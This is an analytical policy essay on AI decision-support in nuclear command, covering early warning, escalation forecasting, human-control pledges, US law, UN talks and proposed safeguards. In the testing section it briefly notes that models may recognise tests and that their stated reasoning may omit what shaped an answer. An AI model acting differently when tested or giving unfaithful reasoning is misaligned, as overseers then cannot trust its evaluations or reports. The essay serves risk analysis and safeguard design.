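Most writing on this subject is pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that a search made with a chatbot found several hundred results on AI and nuclear weapons since 2022, most of them negative. Hardly anyone has tested these warnings on people in a simulated crisis, so their number is weak evidence that they are right.

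The strongest argument that AI could calm a crisis is that it could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk in these ways if states used it properly. A government that expects to detect a real attack and be able to answer it can wait when the evidence is unclear. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if people understand its risks better.

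Suppose, using Schelling's numbers, that better warning on both sides halves the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. The value of surprising the enemy falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss from being surprised shrinks in the same way, and the threshold for striking first rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Schelling drew the odd but sound conclusion that a state can gain by improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense. Good warning software on both sides could therefore be safer than good software on one side.

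AI could also help a tired staff. The US Army's 2023 handbook on military decision-making allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one plan. It also notes that fatigue causes commanders to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on. Software could prepare several options in the time people need for one, including waiting or sending a private message, and lack of sleep would not make it less thorough. It could also list innocent explanations that frightened people had stopped considering. The Taiwan game described earlier gives this idea some support, since GPT-4 proposed plans that the human committee never thought of.

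#### Forecasting how the enemy will react

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to forecast an enemy's response, but opposes letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In his invented example, American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Planners who had thought of this as a conventional operation would see a 12 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation, and might drop it.

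Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can. Nobody knows whether it can, and neither AI nor human planners have a record of past strikes on Chinese bases that could show whether the true risk was 12 per cent or 2. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the value of AI advice has to be judged against the alternative. That is a fair standard, and human advice can be poor, as it was from the American analysts who were so sure of themselves in 1984. A president may still find percentages on a screen more persuasive than an analyst's hunch, even if both are guesses.

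*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, proposes using AI to map possible routes to escalation, perhaps millions of them, without predicting which one events will follow. This seems the most promising version of the idea because people can check many of the results. If one route begins with an air raid that also destroys a nuclear warning radar, staff can find out whether the radar is there. But the software would have to pick out the few routes that matter, and it could pick the wrong ones.

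The Pentagon is currently putting little of its AI effort into uses that might make nuclear crises safer. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. So the AI advice that shapes the next crisis will probably come from systems built for conventional war, which can recommend a target that serves both conventional and nuclear forces even if no one has asked them about nuclear risk.

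### Who gets the time that AI saves

Faster planning, like faster missile warning, can give leaders more time to think or let them act sooner. Suppose software cuts the staff work for a strike from 60 minutes to 20. If the enemy expects the attack to come 40 minutes sooner, it has 40 fewer minutes to decide whether to strike first and good reason to speed up its own staff work. Each side might prefer that both use the time saved to think, but neither can easily see how the other uses it.

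Official statements put more emphasis on speed. The general in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making", though he added that people would keep the authority. Schuler notes that the AI strategy the Pentagon announced in January 2026 covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Even if officials set aside the time AI saves for thought, they may have to spend some of it reading. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

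The Cuban missile crisis shows how time to deliberate can help leaders avoid an attack. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a blockade six days later, although many of his advisers had at first wanted air strikes. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that no sensor could show that there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba, so a "cautious" approach based on the doctrine of the day would have been to destroy the missiles before they were ready. An AI system built on that doctrine might have ranked an air strike as the best option on the first morning. But software that found the launch sites a week earlier would have given Kennedy more time to look for a better option.

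#### Forces that can wait

Whether leaders can use the time depends largely on how well their forces would survive an attack. A state that would lose most of its missiles has to launch them early, while one with submarines that the enemy can't find can wait for more evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that all nuclear powers would then have to assume a higher risk of losing their weapons. A state that can find the enemy's submarines with AI feels secure, but the enemy then has a reason to fire early.

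Success in a conventional war can have a similar effect. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if the United States used AI so well that it was about to win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. The danger would then come from accurate advice that worked as intended.

#### One person or several

If a single leader can order a nuclear strike, the decision depends on how one person reacts to the advice. Suppose instead that three officials must agree, and each has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a mistaken recommendation. If they judge independently, all three will accept it only 12.5 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same briefing from the same system, the figure could be close to 50 per cent again. Requiring agreement also makes a response to a real attack less likely. If each official has a 90 per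 cent chance of recognising the attack, and they judge independently, all three will do so only 73 per cent of the time. This matters most to a state that must launch its missiles before they are destroyed.

The best-known example comes from the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban crisis. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface, and it had lost contact with Moscow. According to crew members' later accounts, the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Arkhipov had the same poor information as the captain but judged it differently. The two might have been less likely to disagree if both had just read the same machine estimate of an 80 per cent chance of war.

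## Rules and safeguards for AI advice in command

Governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but have promised much less about the advice those people receive. Most existing pledges and rules would not prevent the commander in the naval confrontation from ordering a needless strike because a machine recommended it, since a person would still be giving the order. Armed forces can reduce the risk with their own measures, several of which take no time during a crisis.

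### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. The table compares the main statements, using the wording in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State and date | Wording | Does it cover advice? |
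|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", and weapons stay "under human control" | No |
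| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, through "informing" |

Pakistan supports human control over "employment decisions", and it also endorsed the text of a 2024 summit that repeats the words about informing.

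Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the November 2024 statement together. Scharre and Depp, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, called China's agreement "a valuable first step". The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would still comply with it if software wrote every briefing and ranked every option, and the president then chose the first one.

The word "informing" broadens the principle, but nobody has said how much a person has to do to satisfy it. An officer who reads a machine's summary aloud to the president is involved in informing the decision. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't help because it was written for weapons, which have a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. For a briefing, the equivalent might be an officer who has read the underlying reports and can challenge the estimate, or just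 one who forwards it. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed guidelines on AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

Leaders may also have given up little by making these promises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches.

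A pledge could still matter if a frightened government were tempted to automate retaliation, but rivals would have trouble confirming that it had not done so. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's weapons.

### American policy and law

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame this omission on a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still gives the order.

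They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. The chain of command would name one person accountable for each attack involving AI recommendations. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the systems would keep logs and a readable record of their reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", just like a new weapon.

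Some of these rules would be easier to write than to carry out. At a pace of 1,000 targets a day, ten reviewers on duty would have less than five minutes for each target at each of three stages. A commander who followed the rule properly would have to add reviewers or attack fewer targets. Naming an accountable person is easy, but when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect on their errors. An AI's readable reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, as the hint experiments showed.

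In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the rule that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. This protects the human role in the steps after the decision, such as launching a missile. A president could still order a launch because of a false AI estimate without breaching the rule, as long as people carried out the order.

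Section 1533 of the following year's act, which is more relevant to advice, requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Commanders are already using systems that contribute to decisions on the use of force, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing of these systems before the framework is ready.

### International talks and declarations

On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the proposal. States will decide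 only after the drafting whether the text should bind them. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Software that advises a commander mostly falls outside these talks. In their report of 4 September, the experts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and a commander who approves the strike is intervening. The talks are also held under a convention on conventional weapons, so they are unlikely to settle how a president receives nuclear advice.

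The boundary is less clear when the same software serves both people and autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari examines this problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts of the expert group's September report covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The September version refers more loosely to weapons and components "operating together". Read literally, this could include an analysis program merely because it can supply targets to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review the program's legality even if it usually advises people. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old, so the experts may have to debate it again.

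Many of the measures under discussion would suit decision-support systems well. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same experts in the GGE on LAWS, calls on states to test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces and act to reduce automation bias. The July 2026 draft also required predictability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Russia had objected in 2024 to putting such terms into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is partly fair, since "explainability" could mean a list of source reports or a persuasive paragraph, which have very different value to a commander.

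General declarations on military AI do cover advice, but they are not binding. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, governments should train users to avoid automation bias. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon institution, writes that the Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration but appears to give it little attention. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that includes the wording about informing nuclear decisions. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not.

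The UN General Assembly has asked governments for their views on military AI, and in late 2025 it passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Its resolutions do not bind states. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) concluded that none of the main initiatives dealt adequately with the escalation risks of decision-support systems. The Geneva decision does not deal adequately with those risks either.

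### Safeguards that work before a crisis

Armed forces can make AI advice safer without a treaty. The table lists eight safeguards, the part of the risk each one addresses, and a rough estimate of the time each safeguard would take in a crisis.

| Safeguard | What it makes less likely | Time in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on rare events | Wrong or overly aggressive advice | None |
| Limits on approved uses | Wrong or overly aggressive advice | None |
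| Training | Staff miss a flaw or follow bad advice | None |
| Logs | The same error happens again | None |
| Displayed uncertainty | Staff miss a doubtful assumption | Seconds |
| Human judgement recorded first | The commander follows bad advice | A minute or two |
| Independent second source | Staff miss a false alarm | One minute to half an hour |
| Second person to authorise | Nobody stops a mistaken order | Several minutes |

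Crises, like attacks, are rare, which makes the software hard to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 six-hour periods, testers need about 3,000 periods without a false alarm. Collecting these takes about two years on ordinary days, but would take 75 years in crises if the force spends only ten days a year in one. Testers therefore have to invent crises or replay old ones, and a language model may remember the old ones from its training.

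Some useful tests are much quicker. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, changing the countries and checking whether the options leave out answers the model would otherwise give. These tests would reveal inconsistent advice, but not which answer was better. A good result can mislead if the model recognises the test, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment may have done, or if the supplier replaces the model a month later. CSET proposes certifying units repeatedly, which would at least catch some of these replacements.

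Limits on approved uses can keep software away from the questions it handles worst. A headquarters might approve a program for recognising missile launches but not for estimating whether the enemy intends to attack, because developers have plenty of past cases for the first task but not the second. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, would also rule out automated retaliatory launch. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns against joining nuclear and conventional command systems, as the Pentagon plans to do, because badly configured conventional software could then contribute to accidental nuclear use.

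Strict limits on AI advice can also deprive a leader of help. New Paradigms Forum argues that a president with only a few minutes to decide cannot now weigh alternatives carefully, and that AI could estimate the military effects and civilian harm of each one. This is a good argument for allowing AI to estimate damage, but a weaker one for letting it recommend whether to launch, because that decision depends on what the enemy intends and how bad a needless war would be.

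Limits on AI advice fail when staff work around them, or when a chatbot's answer reaches others as an ordinary intelligence report, as happened with the Chinese ship. A president who banned AI advice from the briefing room might still hear it from a general who did not know where it came from. CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and context for using the software, and to adapt its settings as their tolerance for risk changes. That flexibility is sensible, but a commander could use it to loosen the limits when a crisis makes the software least reliable.

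CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their particular role. The evidence that training reduces automation bias is modest. Training helped Skitka's students reject wrong instructions but did not help them notice events the automation missed, and the West Point cadets' better results may have had other causes. Training may also miss the person who matters most, since an examiner cannot disqualify a president, who may first see the software's advice in a real emergency.

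Logs may keep a headquarters from repeating a mistake, though they cannot prevent the first one. A useful log would record the data the system received, the version of the model, its recommendation and what the person did with it. After a few thousand routine decisions, a headquarters could count how often its staff followed wrong advice and learn more about them than it could from an experiment on students. CSET wants an officer in each unit to collect reports of errors, much as the services already do with accidents. But somebody has to act on the reports, and commanders reportedly bypassed the database warnings before the Minab strike.

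### Safeguards that take up a commander's minutes

The easiest change to make during a crisis is to show what the estimate depends on. A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but the range in the earlier example ran from 9 to 91 per cent, and a commander could pick the end that matched an existing fear. It may be more useful to display the assumption that decides the recommendation. In that example, the screen could show that a strike ranks first only if the probability of an attack was above 1 in 660 before the alert. An officer could then dispute that number. Confidence labels have had mixed results in experiments, and a high confidence figure can make people less likely to reject wrong advice.

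Recording a human judgement first protects it from the AI's influence, though the clinicians who answered first also rejected most of the corrections they needed. A headquarters could avoid most of the delay by asking its senior officers every morning how likely an attack is in any six-hour period that day, and using their answer as the base rate. If they wrote down 1 in 1,000, a single alert from the software in the earlier example would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack, and a display showing 90 per cent would need an explanation. The officers should note what they based their estimate on, because it would lose much of its value if they took it from an AI-written summary.

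Checking a second source is the best-supported of these safeguards, because American officers used it to recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It is much weaker if the sources overlap even slightly. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, alerts from two independent systems meant a 99 per cent chance of attack. If a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a shared fault, both systems will give a false alarm together about once in 10,000 periods, and an alert from both will mean only about a 49 per cent chance of attack.

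Buyers should ask what two warning systems have in common, including data suppliers, communication lines and the underlying AI model, because a shared fault could make both raise the same false alarm. Requiring confirmation from a second system can also cause commanders to miss a real attack. An enemy might destroy the second radar before attacking, and commanders who always required confirmation would then take its silence as a sign that no attack was under way.

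Authorisation by a second person is the last check before an attack, so it can catch errors that all the other safeguards have missed. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, takes this rule from nuclear forces and applies it to large autonomous forces. Torges observes that commanders readily accept some safeguards, such as codes that authenticate their orders, because these protect their control. They often resist a second authoriser because it constrains them, and usually no one can impose that constraint without their agreement.

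Most of the military disadvantage of a two-person rule comes from applying it to every launch. A state could require two people to order a first strike but let one person order retaliation after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, so the rule would not slow that retaliation. Launch on warning is a harder case because it is a first strike if the warning is false. Exempting it would leave out the situation in which a false machine estimate is most dangerous. The second person would also need some information that did not come from the first person's briefing.

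### When the enemy will not wait

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The obvious objection is that an enemy about to attack will not wait for anyone to complete the safeguards.

The missile-warning example shows when this objection is right. A one-minute check of whether the heat had moved lowered the expected loss from 60 to about 50, but that calculation assumed that the enemy's remaining launchers would not fire during the check. Let q be the chance that a real attack arrives before the check is finished. Such an attack costs 100, whereas a real attack costs 62 on average if the commander has completed the check. Since 80 per cent of these warnings are real, the expected loss with the check is

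50.2 + 0.8 × (100 − 62) × q = 50.2 + 30.4q

This stays below 60, the loss from striking at once, as long as q is under about 32 per cent. If the attack is equally likely to come at any moment in the next six hours, q is 0.3 per cent for a one-minute check and 8 per cent for a half-hour check. Both are worth making if they are equally informative. If the attack is equally likely to come at any moment in the next two minutes, q is 50 per cent even for the one-minute check, and on these values the commander should strike immediately. But these values put the loss from an unnecessary war at only 60. If that loss were more than 160, as it surely might be in a nuclear war, an 80 per cent warning would not justify a strike at all.

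So the objection is strong only when an attack is minutes away, the state's forces would not survive it and a mistaken strike would do relatively little harm. It also applies only to checks that take time. In the earlier illustration of the chain of failures, 7.3 per cent of recommendations ended in needless escalation under time pressure. Halving the share of bad advice through peacetime testing and limits would cut this to 3.6 per cent. A second authoriser who stopped half of the mistaken orders, instead of a tenth, would cut it to 4.1 per cent but would need several minutes.

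A government can also give itself more time to decide by moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes this, as well as regular reports and independent audits on AI in nuclear operations. A country with submarines that the enemy cannot find could change its plans without waiting for an agreement. This is much harder for a country with only a few missiles in known locations, and a treaty on software would not make those missiles less vulnerable to attack.

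A state can also look for faults in its own systems without its rival's consent. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its nuclear safeguards with AI in mind. Agreements between rivals are more useful where each can observe what the other does. No inspector could confirm that a president had read the source reports before deciding, but two navies could notify each other of exercises and keep a line open for admitting an accidental strike. If the commander's staff had received such a notice and seen the exercise follow the announced schedule, they would have had a reason independent of the software to doubt the 80 per cent estimate.
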